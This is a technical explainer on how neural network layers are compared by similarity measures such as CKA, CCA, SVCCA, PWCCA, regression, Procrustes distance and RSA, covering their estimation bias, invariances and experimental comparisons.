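Their proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only two kinds of neuron, whose activations follow two uncorrelated waves of equal variance. In the first population, every neuron follows the first wave. In the second, a fraction q of the neurons follow the first wave and the rest follow the second. The inner product of the two centred kernels is q, and their norms are 1 and √(q² + (1 − q)²), so the true score is

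CKA = q/√(2q² − 2q + 1).

Now record N neurons from the second population. All that the recording can tell us about q is how many of them follow the first wave. For any estimator, let t_v be its average output when that number is v. Its expected value is then

Σ t_v × (N choose v) × q^v (1 − q)^(N−v), with v running from 0 to N.

However we choose the numbers t_v, this average is a polynomial in q of degree at most N. The true score has the square root of 2q² − 2q + 1 in its denominator. That root doesn't simplify, so the score is not a polynomial in q and can't equal the average over any range of q. An estimator can therefore be right on average only at isolated values of q.

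For instance, suppose q is 0.5, so the true score is 0.707, and we have unlimited examples. With one recorded neuron, the plug-in score is 1 or 0 with equal probability and averages 0.5. With two neurons, it averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.707 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60. The average gets closer to the true score as N grows but stays below it for any finite N.

The leftover bias is usually small. Chun and colleagues compared scores from single samples with scores computed from HSIC estimates averaged over hundreds of samples, where the averaging removes almost all of the bias. The two sets of scores nearly matched except when there were very few neurons.

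### Which sample grows first

The noise formula p/(n + p) leaves the true score of two noise layers unclear, because its limit depends on how the number of examples n and the width p grow. The score goes to 0 if n grows while p stays fixed, and to 1 if p grows while n stays fixed. If both grow in proportion, the score stays constant, for example at 0.5 when n = p.

Murphy and colleagues treat 0 as the correct score for these tables, while Xiong and colleagues use the same kind of noise as their most extreme example of a true score of 1. Both are right, because they answer different questions. The score should be 0 for a finite set of neurons and infinitely many inputs, because one layer's neurons carry no information about the other's. It should be 1 for a fixed set of inputs and infinitely many neurons, because every pair of examples is then the same distance apart in both layers, so the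 layers have the same geometry.

The order in which the numbers of inputs and neurons grow stops mattering when both layers have participation ratios much smaller than the number of recorded neurons. Otherwise, we have to decide whether the neurons or the inputs are the sample before we can call a score biased. HSIC doesn't have this problem, because its plug-in estimate approaches the same value in either order.

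### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Xiong and colleagues therefore study the centered kernel distance (CKD), which combines HSIC values by adding and subtracting instead of dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(K/p₁, K/p₁) + HSIC(L/p₂, L/p₂) − 2·HSIC(K/p₁, L/p₂).

The squared distance between the two centred Gram matrices, after dividing each by its layer's width, is 0 when the scaled matrices are identical and has no upper limit. For the four photographs and the brightness neuron, with n² as the divisor in HSIC, it is 0.125 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.625.

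The two corrections already described are enough to give an unbiased estimate of CKD². The last term uses Song's estimator, and the first two use Song's estimator averaged over pairs of different neurons. The result is unbiased because sums and differences of unbiased estimates are unbiased, but it can be negative when the layers are nearly identical.

Xiong and colleagues also bound how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Here p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons. With ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂,

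Var < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' activations can get. For layers that clearly differ, ten times as many examples and neurons cut the bound on the variance tenfold. For identical layers, they cut it a hundredfold. The number of dimensions in the input space doesn't appear in the rate, so natural photographs need not require vastly more examples than simple patterns. This is a surprising result, because estimating even one neuron's response to every possible photograph gets exponentially harder as the inputs gain dimensions.

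Since ε is a sum, its largest term dominates. An experiment with 10,000 images and 100 neurons in each population has ε = 0.0201. One with 1,000 images and 1,000 neurons in each produces the same amount of data but has ε = 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the number of examples close to the number of neurons, as far as recording constraints allow. The variance followed this pattern in random networks, trained image networks and monkey cortex. CKA behaved much less regularly in the same experiments and has no comparable bound.

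The bound covers error from sampling images and neurons, but it doesn't cover the variation in biological neurons' responses each time an animal sees the same image. If neurons share these fluctuations, the estimate is biased however many images or neurons there are. Showing each image twice removes this bias, provided the calculation never multiplies two neurons' responses from the same showing.

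We give up invariance to isotropic scaling in return for these properties. If we triple the first layer's activations in the example, CKD² rises from 0.625 to 6.625, while CKA stays at 0.707. CKD is therefore a poor choice for comparing layers whose scale is an arbitrary result of training, which is what CKA was meant for. Xiong and colleagues don't present CKD as a general replacement, but they find that CKA was worse than CKD at recovering the order of similarities among four networks and six monkey recordings, especially from small samples. They attribute this to the extra terms that must be estimated in CKA's denominator.

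### Shuffled baselines

Another approach is to keep the plug-in score and measure how high it gets by chance. As in a test of independence, we shuffle the rows of Y, recompute the score, and repeat. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and co-workers) turns this into a corrected score. It takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ, sets everything below τ to zero, and rescales the rest so that the maximum is still 1:

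corrected score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ) for s above τ.

With a threshold of 0.80, a plug-in score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. The result depends on the chosen percentile, so Gröger and colleagues also report how often shuffling gives a score as high as the original score.

This error affects evidence for the claim that models grow more alike as they improve, because better models tend to be wider. With 1,024 examples, the CKA between two noise layers rises from 0.50 to 0.89 as their width grows from 1,024 to 8,192. The effect is smaller in real models, whose variance is spread much less evenly, but it still makes wider models look more alike, as the claim predicts.

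Depth is a second source of inflation, because studies of this kind often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 such pairs. Debiased CKA doesn't correct for this, because the highest of many estimates is too high even if each one is right on average. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* describes a baseline that includes the same search. It applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes all the scores, and keeps the highest.

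Shuffling works with any similarity measure, including nearest-neighbour scores that have no debiased version. Xiong and colleagues accept that shuffling addresses overconfident claims of similarity, but object that it doesn't correct the bias from recording only some of the neurons. A shuffled baseline shows how high unrelated layers can score, but not how much sampling has lowered the score of related ones.

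*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) uses debiased CKA on 1,024 pairs of images and captions to compare a language model with an image model. The score was 0.410 when they averaged the language model's activations over the text it generated and 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt. That difference is too large to be explained by chance variation, which is about 0.001. They still ran a control with shuffled pairs, and report that averaging is a confounder even when the two similarity tables are unrelated.

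*MIRCID* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares CKA scores for representations of equal width. It uses a network to infer 414 biological features from gene-expression data, and reports a debiased linear CKA of 0.28 between those features and the original data. Three generic ways of compressing the same data to 414 columns scored between 0.56 and 0.69, so having fewer columns does not alone explain the low score.

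Beating a shuffled baseline is also easy, because shuffling destroys every link between the two layers, including trivial ones. Two untrained networks would probably beat it, since both respond differently to bright and dark photographs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) therefore includes a random network as a control alongside the shuffled pairs. This control shows how much similarity the inputs can produce without any learning.

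## How CKA relates to CCA, regression, Procrustes distance and RSA

The main alternatives to linear CKA differ from it in how they treat the variance along each direction of activation space. CCA ignores these variances in both layers, linear regression ignores them in one, and Procrustes distance gives large variances less weight than CKA does. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) matches CKA exactly if we centre its tables and compare them using cosine similarity.

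### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the examples. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. If X is the narrower layer, with p₁ neurons, this gives p₁ pairs, with canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, each between 0 and 1.

No actual search is necessary. We first whiten each layer, which means transforming its activations so that they vary equally in every direction. For centred activations, Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) does this, and its columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to its squared Frobenius norm, so the mean squared canonical correlation is

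R²_CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / p₁.

Raghu and colleagues average the correlations without squaring them. This replaces the squared Frobenius norm with the nuclear norm ‖·‖_*, the sum of the singular values.

To relate this to CKA, we put the whitened activations into the CKA formula. Q_XᵀQ_X is the p₁-by-p₁ identity matrix, whose norm is √p₁, and the norm for the other layer is √p₂. Therefore

CKA(Q_X, Q_Y) = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / √(p₁p₂), and so R²_CCA = CKA(Q_X, Q_Y) × √(p₂/p₁).

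For layers of equal width, CCA is linear CKA on whitened activations. When the widths differ, the extra factor lets a narrow layer score 1 if the wide one contains all of its directions. In the four-photograph example, the brightness neuron is the sum of the cat and truck neurons, so its canonical correlation with their layer is 1. Whitening changes only the scale of these two layers, so their CKA stays at 0.707, and multiplying by the extra factor, √(2/1), gives 1.

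CCA ignores invertible linear transformations because X and XA have the same whitened form, up to a rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues point out that any score that ignores orthogonal transformations will also ignore unequal stretching if we whiten both layers first.

### Why CCA fails on wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues prove that no score with this invariance can distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are examples.

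Let X and Y be two layers with n examples and p neurons each, and let Z be any third layer. Suppose that a similarity index s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. If X and Y both have rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). The proof constructs an invertible matrix A such that XA = Y.

1. Rank n requires p ≥ n. Add p − n independent rows to X, all at right angles to the existing ones. The result, X′, is square and invertible.
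2. Extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = (X′)⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Each column of a centred activation matrix sums to zero, so the matrix never has rank n, but the result still holds with n − 1 in place of n. The last row is minus the sum of the others, so we can apply the proof to the first n − 1 rows and the last row follows.

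When a centred layer has rank n − 1, the Gram matrix of the whitened layer, Q_XQ_Xᵀ, equals the centring matrix H = I − **11**ᵀ/n, whatever the activations were. Every example is then equally far from every other. With four photographs, any layer of three neurons that are linearly independent after centring has this rank, so two such layers would have a CCA score of 1 even if one was trained on millions of images and the other contained random numbers.

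R²_CCA becomes unreliable before the width reaches that limit. Each column of Q_X is a unit vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If Y is unrelated to X, its p₂ directions capture on average p₂/(n − 1) of that vector's squared length, and this is also the average R²_CCA. Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons therefore score about 0.51 with 1,000 examples. If their variance is concentrated enough to give participation ratios of only 50, plug-in CKA is about 0.05, but R²_CCA is still about 0.51 because whitening gives every direction equal variance.

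Convolutional layers often exceed the limit. A layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 neurons if we count each position separately, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a similarity score to need more examples than the network needed for training.

The CCA score of 1 can be defended if we consider only the examples used to compute it. With n examples and n independent neurons, a linear classifier can fit any labels, so all such layers offer the same information on those examples. But we usually want to know how well the classifier would label new examples, and its fit to the original ones doesn't show that.

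### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) partly fixes this by applying CCA only to each layer's largest principal components, up to 99% of its variance. The score is the sum of the canonical correlations divided by the number of components in the smaller set.

An invertible linear transformation leaves SVCCA similarity unchanged only if SVCCA keeps the same directions afterwards. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's activations. Its SVCCA similarity to the layer before it was just short of perfect, because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

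SVCCA gives equal weight to every component it keeps and ignores those below the cut-off. Suppose two layers share one large component, and each also has ten small ones, of variance 1, that are unrelated to the other layer's. If the large component has a variance of 90, SVCCA keeps it and nine small ones, and the score is 0.1. If it has a variance of 990, it reaches the 99% cut-off alone, and the score is 1. Linear CKA is above 0.998 in both cases. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and other works use the name SVCCA for slightly different scores. For example, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten components of each layer, whatever their share of the variance, and averages squared correlations.

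Because CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations, Raghu and colleagues can apply a discrete Fourier transform to each filter's grid of activations in a convolutional layer without changing the result. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, the transformed covariance matrix splits into separate blocks. For 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid, one matrix with 65,536 rows becomes 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each. This makes the calculation much faster, but it doesn't create more independent examples.

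Morcos and colleagues proposed a gradual weighting instead of a cut-off. When they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed stable, while others kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise the network didn't need, and that a plain mean of the correlations therefore underestimates similarity.

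Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives the i-th canonical correlation the weight

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|,

where xⱼ is the column of activations for neuron j in X, and hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in X, scaled to length 1. The score is Σαᵢρᵢ/Σαᵢ. Directions that account for more of the layer's activations thus count for more. In a synthetic test with shared signal and unshared noise, this score stayed nearly constant as the share of noise dimensions grew, while the plain mean fell. SVCCA was in between.

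The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on the choice of axes, because each weight is a sum of absolute values. If hᵢ has dot products of 1 and 0 with two neurons, its weight is 1. After the neuron axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both dot products are 0.71, and the weight is 1.41. Squaring the dot products would avoid this, since the squares add up to 1 either way.

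### Linear regression

We can also ask how well the neurons of one layer predict those of the other. Linear regression fits every neuron in X as a weighted sum of neurons in Y, and the fraction of variance it explains is

R²_LR = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F = ‖Q_YᵀX‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F.

The second form holds because the best predictions are Q_YQ_YᵀX, the part of X that lies within the span of Y's neurons.

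Unlike CKA, the R² from regression depends on which layer predicts the other. The cat and truck neurons predict the brightness neuron perfectly, so R² is 1. The brightness neuron explains only half of the variance in the cat and truck neurons, because it responds the same way whichever subject is bright. CKA is 0.707 in both directions. The asymmetry of R² is useful for checking whether one layer contains the information in another, but awkward for a single measure of similarity.

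Regression whitens the layer that makes the predictions and leaves the other alone. Its relation to CKA is

R²_LR = CKA(X, Q_Y) × √(p₂/γ₁),

where γ₁ is the participation ratio of X. Kornblith and colleagues print p₁ in place of p₂ in an equivalent formula, but Q_Y has p₂ columns. The example confirms the correction. When the cat and truck neurons predict the brightness neuron, p₂ is 2, γ₁ is 1 and CKA is 0.707, so the corrected formula gives 1, and the printed one gives 0.707.

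The similarity between these scores is clearest in terms of the layers' principal components. As before, λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to the variances of component i of X and component j of Y, and (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between those two components.

- CCA: ΣᵢΣⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p₁
- Regression of X on Y: ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σᵢλᵢ
- Linear CKA: ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

If the two layers share a component with 90% of the variance and their ten small components are unrelated, CCA gives 0.09, linear regression gives 0.9 and linear CKA gives 0.999.

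PWCCA is close to regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products in its weights and the canonical correlations gives exactly R²_LR. Regression also has CCA's problem with wide layers, but only when Y is the wide one. If Y has rank n − 1, it predicts every X perfectly. Measuring R² on held-out examples avoids this but requires extra data.

Canonical ridge connects CCA, regression and linear CKA. It gives each component the weight λ/(λ + κ), where we choose κ separately for each layer. With κ = 10, a component with λ = 90 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with λ = 1 gets 0.09. With suitable normalisation, setting κ to zero in both layers gives CCA, letting it grow without limit in X alone gives regression, and letting it grow without limit in both gives linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using intermediate values of κ to explore networks. Choosing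 κ by testing on held-out data takes a lot of computation, depends on the sample size, and makes the score harder to interpret.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance keeps the variances but allows only rotations and reflections. It is the distance that remains between two sets of activations after the best such alignment:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F, where Q is orthogonal.

If one layer is narrower, we add columns of zeros to it. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2tr(XᵀYQ), so the best Q is the one that maximises the trace. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Then tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(SVᵀQU). The matrix VᵀQU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. Choosing Q = VUᵀ makes every diagonal entry equal to 1 and reaches this limit. Therefore

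d² = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*.

For the four photographs and the brightness neuron, both squared norms are 4 and the nuclear norm is √8, so d is 1.53. Tripling the first layer's activations raises it to 4.80. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts this dependence on scale with an angular version, which uses

cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F).

In the example, θ is 45 degrees with either scale.

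The numerator of linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖²_F, is the sum of the squared singular values of YᵀX, so large shared components dominate CKA more than they dominate cos θ. These squared singular values are the nonzero eigenvalues of KL. CKA's numerator is the sum of these eigenvalues, while Procrustes distance uses the sum of their square roots. Both measures therefore depend only on the two Gram matrices, even though Procrustes distance seems to need an explicit alignment of neurons.

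### Comparing many networks at once

A distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), so that two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. The inequality hardly matters when comparing a single pair, but many methods for clustering networks or searching for nearest neighbours rely on it. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) set out to build measures that satisfy it.

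The obvious way to turn CKA into a distance, 1 − CKA, fails this test. For example, a layer containing both the cat neuron and the truck neuron has a CKA of 0.707 with a layer containing either neuron alone, while the two single-neuron layers have a CKA of 0 with each other.

| Pair of layers | 1 − CKA | arccos(CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat neuron and both neurons | 0.29 | 45° |
| Both neurons and truck neuron | 0.29 | 45° |
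| Cat neuron and truck neuron | 1 | 90° |

Going through the combined layer gives a total of 0.59, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1. The angles add up correctly. The reason is that arccos(CKA) is the angle between two centred Gram matrices, and angles always satisfy the triangle inequality. To see why, let A, B and C be Gram matrices divided by their norms, and split A and C into a part along B and a part at right angles to it. If the angle between A and B is α and the angle between B and C is β, then

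⟨A, C⟩ = cos α cos β + t sin α sin β,

where t is the cosine between the two parts at right angles to B. Since t is at least −1, ⟨A, C⟩ is at least cos(α + β), so the angle between A and C is at most α + β. Taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar, so we lose nothing by doing it.

Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality for a different reason. Suppose we rotate C to align it as closely as possible with B, then rotate both by the rotation that best aligns B with A. The second rotation doesn't change the distance between B and C, so C ends up at most d(A, B) + d(B, C) from A. The best direct rotation of C onto A leaves it no farther from A than that. Williams and colleagues generalise this argument to any set of distance-preserving transformations that can be undone and combined. For example, allowing only reorderings of neurons gives a much stricter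 distance. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) confirms that the inequality still holds for layers of different widths.

Stretching changes distances, so we can't simply add it to the allowed transformations. But if we whiten the layers first, the angular Procrustes distance between them equals the arccosine of their mean canonical correlation. CCA therefore also has a version that satisfies the triangle inequality, and partial whitening gives a range of distances between Procrustes and CCA.

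Violations occur in practice. Williams and colleagues tested 1 − cos θ, with θ the Procrustes angle, on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 had at least one violation. In the first layer of 2,000 image networks, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs had at least one. The violations also affected later analysis, since clustering the brain regions by 1 − cos θ and by θ gave trees that were only about 85% similar. This is a good reason to use angles when comparing hundreds of networks, but the low rate in the brain data suggests that the choice seldom matters when comparing a few.

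A proper distance also let them place each network as a point in ordinary space. About 20 dimensions were enough to reproduce 95% of the distances to within roughly 5% for the brain regions and 10% for the networks. Two dimensions, a common choice for plots, distorted the distances badly.

Williams and colleagues raise another problem that applies equally to CKA. If we count each position in a convolutional layer as a separate neuron, the allowed rotations include scrambling the positions, so a layer that keeps an object's shape can get a perfect similarity score with one that scatters its pixels in a fixed pattern. Their alternative allows rotations among filters but not among positions.

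### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares the two layers' tables of pairwise dissimilarities, D. The traditional version uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the entries, over all pairs of different examples. A common choice of dissimilarity is the squared distance,

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that centring removes the difference between this table and the one CKA uses. The first term, Kᵢᵢ, is constant along each row, so subtracting row means removes it. The second, Kⱼⱼ, is constant down each column and disappears in the same way. This leaves

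HDH = −2HKH.

In the example, the bright cat has squared distances of 0, 4, 2 and 2 from the four photographs. Each row and column of D has a mean of 2, so centring gives −2, 2, 0 and 0. This is −2 times the first row of K, which is 1, −1, 0 and 0.

The factor −2 appears in both layers' tables and cancels when we take the cosine between the tables. RSA with squared distances, centring and a cosine is therefore exactly linear CKA. Williams notes that mathematicians published essentially the same result in 2013, but that researchers in neuroscience and deep learning largely overlooked it.

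The equivalence also holds for non-linear kernels. For an RBF kernel k, the corresponding dissimilarity is 2 − 2k. It rises with distance and levels off at 2, much like the dissimilarities in topological RSA, a recent variant that emphasises which examples are neighbours.

Most published RSA scores still differ from CKA, because the usual methods skip the centring. These are the scores of the first layer with the two single neurons from earlier:

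| Method | Brightness neuron | Cat-or-truck neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, or RSA with centring and a cosine | 0.707 | 0 |
| RSA with a cosine but no centring | 0.866 | 0.577 |
| RSA with a rank correlation | 0.5 | −1 |

Distances are never negative, so the uncentred cosine is high even for layers with no linear relationship. Williams gives a case with three examples in two dimensions where CKA is 0 and the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for such an arrangement. He leaves open whether RSA should always include centring. The rank correlation avoids this inflation but discards the sizes of the distances. In this small example, the rank correlation happens to match debiased CKA, which also leaves out comparisons of an example with itself.

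Because of the equivalence, results about one method also apply to the other. For example, the error bounds that Xiong and colleagues prove for CKD also hold for the distance between centred RSA tables.

### Nearest neighbours and model stitching

If Nₖ(i) is the set of example i's k nearest neighbours in a layer, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap of two layers is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k.

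Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores rotations, isotropic scaling and any other change that leaves the neighbour sets the same. Unequal stretching can change those sets, as in the example where it moved the dog far from the cat. The overlap has no exact formula in terms of linear CKA, although CKNNA combines the two ideas. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for layers of any width, which is an advantage over plug-in CKA. With k = 10 and 1,024 examples, this is about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is low on a scale from 0 to 1 but far above chance.

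Published CKNNA scores may not be comparable. The formula in *RL's Razor* (2025) uses only shared neighbours in the denominator as well as the numerator, so neighbours found in just one layer no longer lower the score.

Model stitching compares layers by trying to use one in place of the other. Bansal and co-workers used it in 2021 to compare networks. We join the front of one network, up to the layer of interest, to the back of another with a small trainable layer, often a linear one. We then train only this added layer on the original task. If the combined network is about as accurate as the originals, the second network's later layers can use the first network's representation.

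A linear joint can undo any invertible linear transformation of the front network's activations, so stitching largely shares the invariance of CCA, at least if training finds the right weights. Like regression, stitching is asymmetric. A joint could compute the brightness neuron from the cat and truck neurons, but not those two from the brightness neuron. Unlike the other measures, stitching tests the effect on the network's output, so it can miss differences that don't affect the task. It also needs labelled data and a new training run for every pair of layers.

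### What the scores say about linear decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey et al., 2024) interprets several of these scores in terms of how similar the outputs would be if we trained a linear decoder on each layer for the same task, averaged over many tasks. A task is a list z with one target value per example. The targets are random, with an average square of 1 and no correlation between examples (E[zzᵀ] = I).

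The choice of penalty on the decoder's weights determines which score results. Suppose we choose weights w to make the decoder's output Xw agree with z, by maximising zᵀXw − ½‖w‖². The best weights are w = Xᵀz, and the output is XXᵀz = Kz. The decoder for the other layer outputs Lz. The average dot product between the two outputs is

E[zᵀKLz] = tr(KL),

which is the numerator of CKA. In the same way, the average squared length of Kz is ‖K‖²_F, so the denominator of CKA normalises for the typical size of the two outputs.

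If we instead penalise the size of the output, ½‖Xw‖², the decoder becomes ordinary least squares and its output is Q_XQ_Xᵀz. The average dot product is then ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F, the numerator of CCA. Penalising the weights for one layer and the output for the other gives the numerator of regression. CKA and CCA therefore correspond to different decoders. A penalty on the weights discourages the decoder from amplifying weak directions, whereas ordinary least squares does not. Which decoder is more realistic depends on how noisy the activations are and how much data the decoder has.

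The average can hide large differences between tasks. In the example, the decoders for the first layer and the brightness neuron give these outputs:

| Task | Target z | Output from first layer | Output from brightness neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the photograph bright? | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | (4, −4, 4, −4) |
| Is the cat bright? | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| Is it a bright cat or a dark truck? | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, −2, −2, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

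The outputs for the first task agree perfectly apart from scale, while the brightness neuron is useless for the third. A CKA of 0.707 describes neither case. Most of the random tasks in the average are also arbitrary labellings that nobody would want to decode. Harvey and co-workers suggest exploring other distributions of tasks. If we care about one task, it is better to train decoders for it directly.

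We could also compare layers by their information about the input, without restricting ourselves to linear decoders. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar in this sense if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Applying an invertible transformation to a representation, even a non-linear one, doesn't change this similarity. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information as a similarity score for a related reason. If all of a network's layers are invertible, each keeps the full information about the input, so the score would be the same for any two layers.

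### Formulas and invariances

In the table, regression predicts X from Y, and PWCCA takes its weights from X. "Y only" means the score stays the same when the change is made to Y but not when it is made to X. The last column compares the cat and truck neurons with the brightness neuron.

| Measure | Formula for centred activations | Ignores invertible linear transformations | Ignores orthogonal transformations | Ignores isotropic scaling | Example |
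|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²_F / p₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | Mean canonical correlation of the largest components | Only if the same directions survive | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ | Y only | Y only | Yes | 1 |
| Linear regression | ‖Q_YᵀX‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F | Y only | Yes | Yes | 0.5 or 1, depending on direction |
| Raw score (linear HSIC) | ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (n − 1)² | No | Yes | No | 0.889 |
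| Linear CKA, or centred RSA | ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F‖YᵀY‖_F) | No | Yes | Yes | 0.707 |
| Procrustes distance | √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*) | No | Yes | No | 1.53 |
| Angular Procrustes distance | arccos(‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F)) | No | Yes | Yes | 45° |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Mean share of k neighbours in common | No | Yes | Yes | Undefined (tied distances) |

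## Experiments that test the measures against one another

The measures in the table above can rank the same pairs of layers differently. Nobody knows the true similarity of two real layers, or even whether there is such a thing, so every experiment that compares the measures needs its own criterion for judging them.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to test similarity measures. Grounding by design means building groups of networks or layers that should be alike and checking that a measure gives higher scores within groups than between them. Grounding by prediction means checking that networks the measure scores as similar also behave similarly. Both rest on assumptions that may not hold. Networks trained to differ may still have similar representations, and two networks may give different outputs because of their final classifiers rather than the layers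 being compared.

### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. The test left out the last of the ten layers, which outputs the class scores, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11% of the time.

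| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

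For regression and PWCCA, which depend on the order of the two layers, they added the scores from both directions.

Most of the CCA-based scores are close to the guessing rate, and one is far below it, which suggests a systematic error rather than noise. Layer width is a plausible cause. If we count each grid position as a separate neuron, the first layers have 16,384 neurons, the last convolutional layers have 2,304, and the pooling layer after them has 64. Even with all 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 if the wider one has 16,384 neurons and 0.05 if it has 2,304. Matching layers by CCA therefore favours the wide early layers, regardless of what they represent. SVCCA should reduce this problem by dropping small components, but Kornblith and colleagues tried cut-offs from 50% to 99% of the variance and could not recover the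 order of the layers with any of them.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" then repeated the test on Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It used ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers of equal width. Activations were recorded for 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) at four points in every sublayer. Guessing the matching sublayer at random would succeed 8% of the time.

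| Measure | After layer normalisation | After scaling each neuron | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

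Every measure easily beats guessing, and CCA beats linear CKA at three of the four points. So the result for convolutional networks shows that CCA can fail badly when layers differ in width and some have many neurons relative to the number of examples, but not that CCA is generally unable to identify layers. The Transformer experiment removed both problems and also changed the architecture and the task, so we can't say how much each change contributed. Linear CKA's near-perfect accuracy on convolutional networks didn't carry over to Transformers.

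The first two columns give some support to the argument that a similarity measure should not ignore unequal stretching. Between these two points, each sublayer multiplies every neuron by its own learned factor. CCA ignores such changes, so its accuracy stays at 87.8%, while that of linear CKA rises from 78.6% to 95.6%. So the factors must be similar enough in separately trained networks to help identify the sublayer.

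Layer matching is a narrow test, though. A score that depended only on a layer's depth would pass it perfectly, even though it could not distinguish a good network from a bad one.

### Deleting components

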